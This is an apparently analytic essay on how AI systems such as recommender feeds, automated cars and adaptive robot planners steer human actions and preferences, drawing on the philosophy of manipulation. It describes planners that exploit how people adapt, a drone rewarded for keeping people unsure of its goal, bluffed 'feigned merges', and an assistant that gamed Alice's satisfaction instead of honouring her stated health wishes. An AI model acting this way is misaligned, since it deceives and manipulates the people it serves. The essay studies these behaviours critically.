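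Even if researchers could solve all these measurement problems and knew θ exactly, the model wouldn't show which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100.

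The numbers are the same as Bob's, and the nudges move Diana between her two states just as the posts move Bob between his. Any rule that uses only states, transitions and rewards must therefore treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the feed to influence Bob, although others would find the nudge paternalistic.

One could object that the model is too sparse, and that a fuller one would include the facts that exercise is good for Diana and the theories Bob reads are false. Carroll and colleagues grant that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that designers could elicit and represent everything that matters. The example therefore shows that this much structure is not enough, but not that every formal model would fail.

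They suggest that the model might be improved by letting reward functions score the move from one cognitive state to another. Diana could then tell the trainer, while still tired, that she doesn't want the nudge but would be glad to become someone who does. In the current model, she can express such a wish only indirectly, through the scores for individual actions.

The problem also arises when preferences don't change. Two automated cars might each slow down to hold back the traffic behind them, one to protect people at the scene of an accident and the other to delay a rival company's van. The positions, speeds and rewards in the model could be identical, and the drivers behind could have the same θ throughout, but only the second car's behaviour seems objectionable.

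## How repeated steering of actions can change habits and preferences

A commuter who has braked for merging cars twice a day for a year has had far more time to change than a driver who brakes once. Franklin and colleagues claim more generally that preference change is an "externality" of behaviour change, the economists' term for a cost or benefit that falls outside a transaction and is therefore ignored by the people making it. If the claim is right, anyone who tries to change only what people do will also change what people want, and will probably not take this into account.

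The claim challenges a common defence of nudges. Practitioners argue that a nudge merely influences behaviour because it changes how people encounter their options without removing any. Franklin and colleagues reply that behaviour and preferences affect each other. They add that practice can change preferences by making things easier, since people tend to prefer what they find easy. A driver who often has to let cars in may get better at it and come to mind it less.

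The claim that repeated steering can change preferences is partly true by definition, because Franklin and colleagues count habits as preferences. If a preference is instead a ranking of outcomes, the claim requires evidence that acting differently changes the ranking.

### Liking what one has chosen

Franklin and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Dan Ariely and Michael Norton on how actions create preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic explain the idea in *Does choice change preferences?* (2021) with the example of a shopper who cannot remember whether she likes a brand of shampoo. She remembers buying it, infers that she must have had a good reason, and buys it again. She may have forgotten that she was in a hurry or that the shampoo was on offer. Similarly, a driver who lets a car in every morning might conclude that they are patient, and forget that the car left them little choice.

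Most of the evidence comes from a design that the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The standard explanation is that people feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, at having turned down something good or picked something with flaws, and they reduce it by changing how much they like the items.

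Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) showed that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's liking had changed. Suppose a person's true liking is 6 for one album and 8 for another, and each rating is one point too high or too low. Both albums get a 7 only if the first is rated too high and the second too low. The person then chooses the album they like more. Their second ratings average 6 and 8, so on average the rejected album appears to lose a point and the chosen one to gain a point. As *When Flexibility Is Stable* notes, this artefact shrinks if people choose more randomly, so its size has to be measured.

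Researchers have found ways around the problem. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes a control condition in which participants rate the items twice and only then choose. The choice comes too late to affect either rating, so any difference between the chosen and rejected items is an artefact that researchers can subtract. In another design, the screen showed nonsense strings for two milliseconds, and participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations. Such a choice cannot reflect a preference, yet participants came to like the destinations they thought they had picked. When a computer made the choice, their liking stayed the same.

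Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They found an effect of 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that selective publication explained it. Choosing something seems to make people like it more, though by less than psychologists had thought.

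The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had people in the UK choose between real lotteries. Participants first chose between lottery A and another that the researchers had randomly made either plainly better or plainly worse, so chance determined whether a sensible participant would choose A. They then chose between A and a new lottery, where neither was obviously better. If choosing A made people like it, those who had just chosen it should have picked it more often the second time than those who had just rejected it. The two groups picked it almost equally often. Choices about money and odds leave people less room for doubt about what they like than choices about holiday destinations do.

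These results suggest that a feed has more potential than a merging car to change people's preferences through the choices they make. Dissonance theory predicts the largest changes after difficult choices between options that a person likes about equally. A feed user choosing between two appealing clips faces much the same kind of choice as Brehm's participants did, and may do so dozens of times a day. The driver in the merge example has an easy choice between braking and a near-collision, so they have little to rationalise.

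These experiments mostly measured a single choice and asked for new ratings soon afterwards, so we can't simply multiply an effect of 0.40 by the number of clips someone watches. One research team retested its participants three years later and reported a lasting effect. Izuma and Murayama doubt this result, partly because participants made the control choice three years after the original one, when their choices may have been largely random. The team also did not report a significant difference between the two conditions at the later date.

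### Habits and the removal of a nudge

A nudge can keep working for years without changing anyone's habits or preferences. If an app plays the next clip automatically and people watch more as a result, the extra viewing may last only as long as the setting is on. To find out whether the setting has changed its users, the company has to turn it off and see whether they still watch more.

Suppose a user watches two clips a night without autoplay and five with it. If they go back to two when autoplay is turned off, it only steered their actions. If they still watch five, they may have formed a habit, or they may have come to like the clips more. Changing the cue that prompts them to watch can help distinguish a habit from a changed preference. A user who opens the app out of habit whenever they sit on a particular sofa may stop after moving to a house without it, but someone who has come to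 enjoy the clips will look for them in the new house too.

How long a nudge's effects last after it is removed therefore depends on which of these it has changed. Franklin and colleagues call for experiments that vary people's behaviour, skills or surroundings and measure preference as the main outcome.

### Drivers and pedestrians who meet automated cars

Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues (2014), in *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, asked 30 people to follow a car on a simulated motorway. Platoons of automated vehicles drove alongside them, with gaps between the vehicles of 0.3 seconds (9 metres at 30 metres per second) in some runs and 1.4 seconds (42 metres) in others. Next to the tightly spaced platoons, participants followed the car ahead more closely and spent more time within one second of it, which the researchers treated as unsafe.

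The change did not carry over from one kind of platoon to the other, and the researchers suggest that it does not last. This is evidence that participants did not form a new habit or preference. They may have used the platoon as a guide to what was normal only while it was present.

Drivers on real roads also seem to behave differently around automated cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which people accepted smaller gaps in front of an automated car and followed it more closely. Soni and colleagues think participants were exploiting the car's defensive driving. According to *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), researchers in the Netherlands likewise found that drivers might exploit such cars by merging abruptly in front of them. Others replied that drivers respond to how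 much they trust the technology rather than to how the car drives. Both explanations assume that drivers have expectations about the car, but they disagree about where those expectations come from.

Expectations would also explain why, in field experiments described in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025), people drove differently behind an automated car only if they could recognise it as one. The article also reports that drivers following automated cars appeared to have different preferences from drivers following humans when researchers inferred reward functions from driving data. But a driver who expects the car ahead to brake smoothly can follow it more closely while caring about safety as much as before. Anyone who inferred reward weights from following distance alone would mistake that expectation for a lower weight on safety, much as fitting weights to distracted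 drivers mistakes a lapse of attention for a preference.

Some of the difference may not come from the drivers. *Beyond behavioural change* examines data from Lyft's automated cars and finds other reasons for the shorter gaps behind them. For example, automated cars drive more steadily than people, and the two kinds of car were recorded in different traffic conditions. These comparisons are also between two kinds of lead car, rather than between the same driver before and after months of exposure, so they can't show that anyone has changed over time.

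Two virtual-reality studies looked at pedestrians crossing a four-lane road without a marked crossing. In *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), participants answered the same survey before and after meeting automated cars. Their trust in the cars and their attitude toward them improved significantly, though less often among people who crossed aggressively. Trust is a belief about the cars, and the better attitude may follow from that belief. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) found that people's past crossing behaviour did not significantly predict their behaviour in the experiment. They seem to have responded to what they learned there rather than carrying over old walking habits.

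The clearest evidence of change over repeated encounters comes from Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. They used a planner that treats each encounter as a new leader–follower game, and rewarded the car for slowing the human down. Each participant encountered the car 36 times, with 12 encounters on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. Ten people drove in a simulator, and 45 others watched animations online and chose whether to yield or pass.

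At first the car could get people to slow down. By the last encounters, the online participants passed it significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at first. The ten drivers got significantly further along the road in all three settings. They had practised beforehand until they scored like experts, so better driving skills are unlikely to explain the change.

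Again, the participants' expectations most plausibly changed. They earned points for making progress and avoiding crashes, and the scoring stayed the same throughout. They learned how the car behaved, and so how to get past it.

### Robots that plan for the next encounter

A planner that assumes a fixed response will keep making the same mistake with such drivers. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, propose a robot that learns how its partner changes from one encounter to the next. In their example, a self-driving car meets the same human driver every day on a similar commute, and sometimes needs to slow the driver down before roadworks. If the car brakes suddenly today, the driver will slow down too, but may well overtake it tomorrow.

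Xie and colleagues summarise how the partner will behave in encounter i as a *latent strategy*, z(i), such as "follow the car" or "avoid it". The strategy stays the same during an encounter and can change afterwards:

z(i+1) ~ f(z(i), τ(i))

Here τ(i) is everything the robot experienced in encounter i, and f gives the probability of each new strategy. The robot never sees the strategy, z. It trains a neural network to predict the next strategy from the last encounter, and tests the prediction by whether it helps forecast what happens next. It then learns to maximise its reward over all encounters, with later ones counting somewhat less. Influencing later strategies can therefore increase its total reward, even though nobody rewards the robot for the influence itself. In the commuting example, the car first builds the driver's trust so that the driver follows it, then gradually slows down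 near the roadworks.

The researchers tested the method in simulations and on two robot arms playing air hockey. The opponent aimed away from wherever the robot had last blocked, and the robot learned to block in places that led the opponent to aim where blocking was easiest. Like the users in the simulated feeds, the robot's partners changed by rules researchers chose, so the tests show what the robot can learn but not how people change.

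Later versions widened the range of partners. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) steers partners towards strategies that do not change. *RILI* (2022) handles partners who change the way they adapt, and in its tests they had a 1 per cent chance of doing so after each encounter. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), efficient robots identify how a partner adapts and "exploit those dynamics" to bring about strategies that suit the robots.

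Sagheb and colleagues tested the approach on people. Their planner tracks both the person's current strategy and how that strategy is changing. Twenty drivers interacted with it 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, and did the same with two simpler planners. By the end, the simpler planners no longer influenced the drivers, even though the researchers had added random noise to one of them. The new planner still slowed drivers on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the intersection, where it also had fewer collisions than the others. Drivers found it harder to predict and felt that they had to change their own driving more.

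In a related test with 11 people, the researchers gave a drone an extra reward for keeping each person unsure of its goal. The drone switched unpredictably between bold and cautious crossings, and people gave way to it more consistently over 25 meetings. It kept its influence by preventing people from forming an accurate belief about it.

These robots have goals about movements, like the merging car, but they gain by changing something in the person that lasts until the next meeting, like the feed. In terms of causal influence diagrams, they have a control incentive over z. The method doesn't restrict z to expectations. Sagheb and colleagues say that such a latent variable could represent a person's strategy, their willingness to adapt, or their reward and preferences. If making someone less impatient were the most reliable way to get them to yield, such a planner could learn to do that,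 and its engineers might not be able to tell.

### How a fleet could gain from timid drivers

The earlier merge example shows how such an incentive could arise on a commuter route. The car receives a penalty of 5 for waiting, none for merging if the driver brakes, and 100 for merging if they don't. Suppose a driver brakes with probability 0.90. Merging then has an expected penalty of 10, so a car that plans for one encounter waits. It waits the next day too, because waiting has not changed how likely the driver is to brake.

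Now suppose that each merge makes the driver more timid and raises the probability of braking by 0.02, up to a maximum of 1.

| Encounter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected penalty for merging | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total if the car always merges | 10 | 18 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
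| Total if the car always waits | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

From the seventh encounter on, always merging has a lower total penalty than always waiting, and the difference grows by 5 with each encounter. The feed that showed unpopular politics clips until its user came to like them also got worse results at first in exchange for better ones later.

Making a driver more cautious would rarely be worthwhile for a single privately owned car, because it might not meet that driver again and other cars would get the benefit. A company that runs most of the automated cars on the route would get the benefit itself. The process is also dangerous, because the chances of the driver not braking add up to 0.3 near-collisions per driver, which would be 300,000 in a city with a million drivers.

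The company gains equally whatever has made the driver timid. The driver may have learned that these cars don't stop, may brake out of habit, or may have come to dread near-collisions more, so that their penalty for one is 80 instead of 50. Truthfully telling the driver that the cars now always give way should reverse the learned expectation, but it would do less to change a habit and would not reduce the dread of near-collisions.

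It is uncertain whether real drivers would become timid. In the experiment by Sagheb and colleagues, people who repeatedly met the ordinary planner became bolder, and if merging lowers the probability of braking, a fleet that plans ahead should merge less. But there is some evidence that a car can train people to give way. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people played 20 rounds of an online game in which they and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Whoever started closer had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

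Eighteen players met a cautious car that backed off the bridge if they drove onto it. About 15 per cent of all players never took advantage of the car, but most of the others who met the cautious car did so repeatedly once they discovered they could. The remaining 37 players met a car that retaliated. If a player took the car's turn, it sounded its horn in the next round and blocked the bridge for about 18 seconds. Most of these players soon stopped. One said a single round was enough to show them that they lost more than they gained.

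That is a change in what the players expected, since they wanted the money throughout. In a survey afterwards, 73 per cent of those who had met the retaliating car called their own driving fair, compared with 32 per cent of the others. They may have come to care more about fairness, but the fact that they had driven more fairly is enough to explain the answer.

Cooper and colleagues wanted to protect the car's right of way, and many people would approve. But they also calculated that the car would earn most by always crossing first, regardless of who was closer. A company could use the same threat of delay to defend its own turn or to take other people's turns.

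### Influence that ends with the display

Feeds often steer actions without any lasting effect on the person, most simply through the order of a list. Suppose 90 per cent of users look at the top item, 20 per cent look at the tenth, and 30 per cent of those who look at a certain clip pick it. Then 27 per cent of all users pick the clip when it is at the top, and 6 per cent when it is tenth. If the company moves it from the top to tenth place, the extra clicks disappear, although users like the clip as much as before.

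A momentary influence can still lead to a lasting one. A recommender that wrongly counts the extra clicks as a sign that people like the clip will keep it at the top. People also tend to come to like things merely because they have encountered them often, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe it as robust across many domains. Repeatedly showing someone a clip to get a click could therefore change their taste, even if the act of choosing it does not.

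Whether an influence lasts is therefore separate from whether it changes a preference. A mood can change how someone evaluates things and pass by evening, while an expectation about a car can last for years. The table below gives a documented example of each combination. Neither of the lasting examples is clearly a change of preference, and the road example is known to have lasted only from one encounter to the next within an experiment.

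| | Passing | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| **Road** | Drivers follow the car ahead more closely while a tightly spaced platoon is alongside, with no carryover (Gouy and colleagues). The situation changed, and perhaps the drivers' sense of what was normal. | Drivers yield less and less to a car that repeatedly tries to slow them down (Sagheb and colleagues). Their expectations of the car changed. |
| **Feed** | Users of X report less anger and sadness while their feed shows fewer hostile posts, but no significant difference in a later survey (Piccardi and colleagues). Their mood changed. | Users of X who switch to its algorithm follow more conservative activists, and people who switch it off keep the accounts they follow (Gauthier and colleagues). Their situation changed, and perhaps their beliefs. |

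## What can be wrong with steering an action while leaving preferences alone

Joseph Raz holds in *The Morality of Freedom* that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). This contrast seems to fit the merging car and the feed.

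The merging car changes the driver's options, because holding their speed was safe a moment earlier and now risks a crash. A driver who objects would most naturally say that the car forced them to brake or put them in danger. Complaining that the car had corrupted their will would be odd, since they braked for a reason they still accept. The feed user who came to prefer politics had the same two clips to choose from throughout, so their complaint would have to be about the change in their preferences.

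But Raz's description of manipulation also covers how a person reaches decisions. A car can lead a driver to decide badly without changing what the driver wants. A car that leaves preferences alone could therefore coerce a driver, manipulate them or do neither.

It isn't obvious that a forced brake counts as coercion. Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite Allen Wood's definition, on which coercion reduces a person's acceptable choices to one. In the earlier merge example, the driver loses 2 points for braking and 50 for a near-collision, so braking is arguably the only acceptable choice. But a fallen tree would leave the driver with the same choice without anyone coercing them. A pedestrian on a crossing also leaves drivers with one acceptable choice, and is entitled to do so. So it matters who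 removed the other options and whether they were entitled to. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's account is deeply relational, which suggests that he too cared about more than the number of options.

### What makes an influence manipulative

In his encyclopedia entry, Robert Noggle sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which describe it as bypassing a person's reason, tricking them, or applying pressure short of coercion.

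Subliminal advertising would bypass reason if it worked as well as people imagine. The merging car does nearly the opposite. Its planner calculates the driver's best response and relies on the driver to work out the same response, so it can't steer someone who is looking at a phone.

A more promising version of this account treats manipulation as hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. People who don't know about an influence can't consent to it and may fail to resist it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues largely agree, and they class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. Noggle objects that nagging and guilt trips are usually obvious to the target, yet people readily call them manipulation.

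On trickery accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear. Pressure accounts cover nagging and emotional blackmail, which make refusing unpleasant, though most supporters of these accounts think pressure is only one form of manipulation. Noggle unites trickery and pressure by proposing that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes, including giving in against their better judgement.

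Carroll, Chan and colleagues compare definitions of manipulation by AI along four axes. *Incentive* is whether the system gains from influencing the person, *intent* is whether it plans to, *covertness* is how unaware the person is of the influence, and *harm* is whether the influence leaves them worse off.

Outsiders find it hard to establish the intent of a commercial feed, but a car's planner is easier to assess. Henry Ashton proposes that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The 2016 merging planner meets all four conditions, and Sadigh and colleagues write that its actions "purposefully change human state". *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Chari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) goes further and makes influence a design requirement.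 Engineers write a goal, such as slowing a driver to a chosen speed, as a constraint that the car's controls gradually satisfy.

Intent in this sense describes how the car plans and doesn't make it a moral agent. If a merge wrongs a driver, the people who designed or run the car are responsible. Incentive and intent are also present when a car merges politely, so only covertness and harm can help separate acceptable steering from objectionable steering.

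### Five cases on the road

The driver's preferences stay the same in all of these cases.

| Case | What the car does | What the driver doesn't know | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalled merge | Indicates, waits for a wide gap and moves over | Nothing important | None |
| Tight merge | Moves into a gap so small that the driver has to brake hard | Nothing important | Pressure and imposed risk |
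| Feigned merge | Moves over as if it will come in regardless, but will pull back if the driver holds their speed | That it would pull back | Deception |
| Blocking | Slows down in front of the driver so that they change lanes | Why it is slowing | Lost options and a hidden purpose |
| Singling out | Merges only ahead of drivers whom its software rates as cautious | Why it chose them | Unfairness |

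When a car signals before merging, the other driver can see what it is about to do and can choose whether to make room. If they ease off to let it in, this is closer to persuasion than to coercion. They may still lose a little time, and on one definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. But if so small a harm made an influence wrong, it would be wrong to change lanes in traffic. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also mention a stricter proposal, which counts all intentional influence as manipulation whether or not it does harm. They object that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them. The proposal is too broad for driving because it would count even a signalled merge as manipulation.

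Klenk suggests in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that manipulators choose a method because it works and not because it reveals reasons to the other person. A planner that only maximises reward chooses every manoeuvre because it works, so by this test even its signalled merges would be manipulative. The test works better if we apply it to the designers, who may have added the indicator to give other drivers a reason to make room.

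In the tight merge, the driver correctly believes that the car is coming in, and braking is the right response, so the merge is not manipulation on the hidden-influence, trickery or mistake accounts. It does pressure the driver, probably enough to count as coercion rather than manipulation. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that coercion involves incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them, and avoiding a crash is surely such an incentive.

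The driver can also complain that the car put them in danger, whether or not it influenced what they did. If they had been looking at their phone and never noticed the car, it would not have steered them, but it would have put them in even more danger.

In the **feigned merge**, the car moves over as in the tight merge, but its software will make it pull back if the driver holds their speed. The driver would lose nothing by holding speed and loses 2 by braking, but brakes because they wrongly believe they would lose 50 by holding speed. The merge doesn't change the weights of 2 and 50, and with the right information the driver would have held their speed.

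This is manipulation on the hidden-influence, trickery and mistake accounts. It also fits Massimo Renzo's view that a manipulator uses a person's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. It fits Raz's description too, because it interferes with how the driver reaches a decision.

In a single encounter, the feigned merge has an advantage over the tight merge because it gets the same result with less risk of a crash. But it still takes the decision away from the driver by misinforming them, and if drivers learned that cars often bluff, some would hold their speed when a car was really coming in.

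Suspecting a bluff may not help the driver much either. The expected loss from holding speed is 50 times the probability that the car is really coming in, so braking is better whenever that probability is above 4 per cent. A driver who is 90 per cent sure the car is bluffing should still brake. The car therefore influences the driver through pressure as well as deception.

A navigation app could also get the driver to brake by falsely reporting a stopped lorry ahead. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a false warning changes only what someone believes, while a bluffing threatener also takes advantage of a power to hurt them and so limits what they can practically do. He compares this to the difference between theft by fraud and theft by robbery. A car that feigns a merge makes no verbal threat, but it resembles a bluffed threat because the manoeuvre works through drivers'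 knowledge that cars can hit them.

A merge is deceptive if the car chooses a movement because it makes the car look committed when it isn't. Being ready to abandon the merge doesn't by itself make it deceptive, since a safe car must always be ready to do that. If the car indicates and edges over while leaving the other driver room to refuse, that driver has an accurate idea of what will happen.

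The 2016 planner cannot plan such a bluff, because the driver in its model knows the car's plan and would have no reason to brake for a car that will pull back. But Dragan also describes robots that model what people believe about them and choose movements that make those beliefs more accurate. With a different reward, similar mathematics could produce movements that make them less accurate. The nudges that test whether a driver is paying attention are a borderline case, since the driver may think the car is coming in when it is only gathering information.

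A driver blocked by a slow car can see the car, but not that it is slowing to make them change lanes. This can be manipulation on the hidden-influence account, even if the driver has no false beliefs about the road.

Noggle describes an example by Joel Rudinow that helps show why philosophers disagree about such cases. A man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The psychiatrist on duty doesn't believe him, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. The man has deceived the officer, but he has only arranged the psychiatrist's situation so that she has to do what he wants. The blocked driver is much like the psychiatrist. Claudia Mills prefers to keep the word "manipulation" for influences on a person's internal state. By contrast, *Manipulative Actions*, a 1996 paper by Noggle, attributes to Rudinow the idea that manipulation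 involves manoeuvring someone into a situation with very limited options, which would make blocking a clear case of manipulation.

Blocking can also benefit the driver. In the simulation in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, getting the blocked driver to change lanes raised their speed by about 20 per cent. Whether the block harmed the driver depends on what it is compared with. They did better than if they had stayed behind the automated car, but that car was what had been holding them up, and they might have done better still if it had moved out of the way.

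A car can single out cautious drivers without any engineer deciding to target them. In the earlier merge example, the car merges only if the other driver is more than 95 per cent likely to brake. If cautious drivers brake 99 per cent of the time and bolder ones 90 per cent, the car will merge in front of the cautious drivers and wait for the others.

*Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that estimates each driver's attitude to risk from their driving style. It gives way to aggressive drivers and keeps a greater distance from them. This makes sense for safety. With the invented probabilities, merging in front of a bold driver leads to a near-collision one time in ten, compared with one in a hundred for a cautious driver.

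Steering drivers' actions without changing their preferences can leave cautious drivers to do most of the braking. Suppose automated cars merge 100 times in front of a group of 100 drivers, 20 of whom are cautious. If the cars chose at random, each driver would face one merge on average. If they choose only cautious drivers, each of those 20 faces five on average.

These drivers are right to brake and have no false beliefs about the danger, so the trickery and mistake accounts don't apply. They don't know why the cars chose them, but the merge would work just as well if they did. Rudinow's definition of manipulation includes playing on a supposed weakness, though it seems wrong to call careful driving a weakness. The better complaint is that it is unfair to impose extra burdens on people because they drive carefully.

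Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right. Her view suits this case, since we can object to the unfairness without first deciding whether it counts as manipulation. Klenk connects unfairness to manipulation by proposing that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the relevant way, which doesn't require the technology to have intentions. Whether that condition holds here is debatable. The unfair selection explains why these drivers had to brake so often, but each time they braked because a car was in front of them, as they would have if they had been chosen at random.

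### Whether the rules of the road excuse the influence

Defenders of automated cars can point out that drivers influence one another all the time. Someone who lets three cars in on the way to work will need others to let them in on the way home. Shared rules and customs, including legal limits on forcing others to brake, determine how much drivers can ask of each other. If an automated car merges as a considerate person would, it seems to matter little that its software predicted the other driver's response.

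A car can't avoid affecting the traffic around it, but that doesn't justify every effect its designers choose. Noggle imagines a job applicant on a subway train so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He sees a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps the rival out of the door just before it closes. He isn't excused for bumping his rival off the train just because he was bound to bump into someone.

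The defence therefore has to rely on the shared rules. Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. Players accept trickery as part of many games, but drivers have not accepted it in the same way, and they need to trust what other vehicles appear to be doing. So the rules that make the signalled merge acceptable also give drivers a reason to object to the feigned merge.

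Critics can reply that the driver never agreed to this particular encounter and can't decline it, because it begins when the car moves over and ends within seconds. The driver could avoid all such encounters only by giving up driving. The driver may also bear a risk without any benefit. Dragan notes that the car has the same objective as its passenger but a different one from other drivers.

Suppose the driver in the merge example brakes with probability 0.96. The car's expected penalty is then 4 if it merges and 5 if it waits, so it gains 1 point by merging. The driver's expected penalty rises from 0 to 0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 50 = 3.92. If the two sets of points are comparable, the driver loses almost four times as much as the car gains.

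The driver might get this back over time if automated cars also make room for them or make traffic flow better. Cautious drivers whom the cars single out are less likely to get it back, because they give way more often than others give way to them. A driver who did get it back could still object to being bluffed.

An influence can therefore be unacceptable even if it leaves someone's preferences intact. The feigned merge deceives the driver and the tight merge endangers them, though neither changes what they want. The driver can object to both by the standards they already held.

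## What changing a preference adds to the moral problem

A driver who learns that a merge was a bluff can judge it by the standards they had before the car moved over. The feed user who came to prefer politics to cookery will probably say they are happy with their feed if asked, but they would be judging it by tastes that the feed produced.

### The lost standard

The strongest argument for a moral difference between the two kinds of influence is that changing a person's preferences can itself produce their later approval of the change. People often defend an influence by pointing out that the person is glad of it afterwards, but this defence works only if the influence did not also produce the gladness. When a system changes what someone wants, their later satisfaction shows that the change took hold, whether or not it was good for them.

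Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries raises her satisfaction more than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, without guilt and truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her at the start. A doctor could correct a false belief that fast food is harmless, but if Alice has come to care less about her health, learning the facts won't make her less satisfied.

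Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, raised a related problem for the view that we should satisfy people's desires. A fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The fox has an *adaptive preference*, one that changes without the agent realising it, because an option seems out of reach. If only satisfied desires count, keeping the grapes from this fox does it no harm. And if desires adapted without limit, people would end up satisfied whatever anyone did, so we could not use their satisfaction to decide what to do.

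The fox in the fable decided that the grapes it couldn't reach were sour, though nobody had set out to change its mind. Steering a person's actions could change their preferences in the same way. A driver who spends a year behind cautious automated cars may stop minding the delay, although the cars restricted only what the driver could do.

A test for nudges has a similar weakness. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". In 2019 Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul pointed out that this test has difficulty with choices that transform the chooser. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives the example of someone who firmly opposes adopting a child until the government wears them down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. They come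 to love the child so much that they are glad when they learn what the government did, so the nudge passes the test. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no unique answer for such choices, because people might be happy with either outcome.

The lost-standard argument removes a defence of the influence, but neither it nor the earlier self's disapproval proves that the influence was wrong. Someone who despised foreigners and lost that contempt after living abroad has also lost the standard by which they would once have objected to the change, and few people would regret that.

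### Spread, detection and reversal

Changing a preference can also affect many more choices than a forced brake does. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, describe someone whose ambition to become an astronaut gives them smaller goals, such as getting fit, which lead them to prefer a chickpea salad to a burger. Replacing that ambition could also change what they eat for lunch. Similarly, a new taste for politics affects what a user picks from every later list, including lists on other platforms.

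Changes in preference are also harder to detect than changes in momentary actions. When a driver brakes, the car's records can show what the car did just before, but a taste may take months to shift, and behaviour alone cannot establish that it has. Researchers cannot rely on complaints either, because people who are content with their new tastes have little reason to complain.

A changed preference may be difficult to reverse. After a forced brake, the driver can usually speed up again, but someone with a new preference would have to want the old one back before trying to recover it. Pettigrew notes that second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones, so a person who now likes political outrage may also like being someone who cares about politics.

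These three differences are tendencies with exceptions. Most of the persuasive effect of a single conversation with an AI model faded within months. Forced braking that ends in a serious collision does harm that is much harder to undo than a taste for political clips.

### Three objections

Teachers, friends and therapists change what people want, and many of those people are grateful. Kanwal and Tran point to Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desire through habit, and to public health campaigns that treat the desire to smoke as something to change. Refusing to change anyone's preferences can do harm too. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that always serves the preferences its user started with. If the user at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

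This objection defeats a ban on changing preferences, but a defender of the lost-standard argument need not support one. The researcher Nora Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects there is something valuable in it and spends weeks listening attentively. The other joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. They end up with the same taste, so the second change must be objectionable because of how it happened. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, makes a similar distinction and applies it to AI systems, which could cause illegitimate changes of value or prevent legitimate ones.

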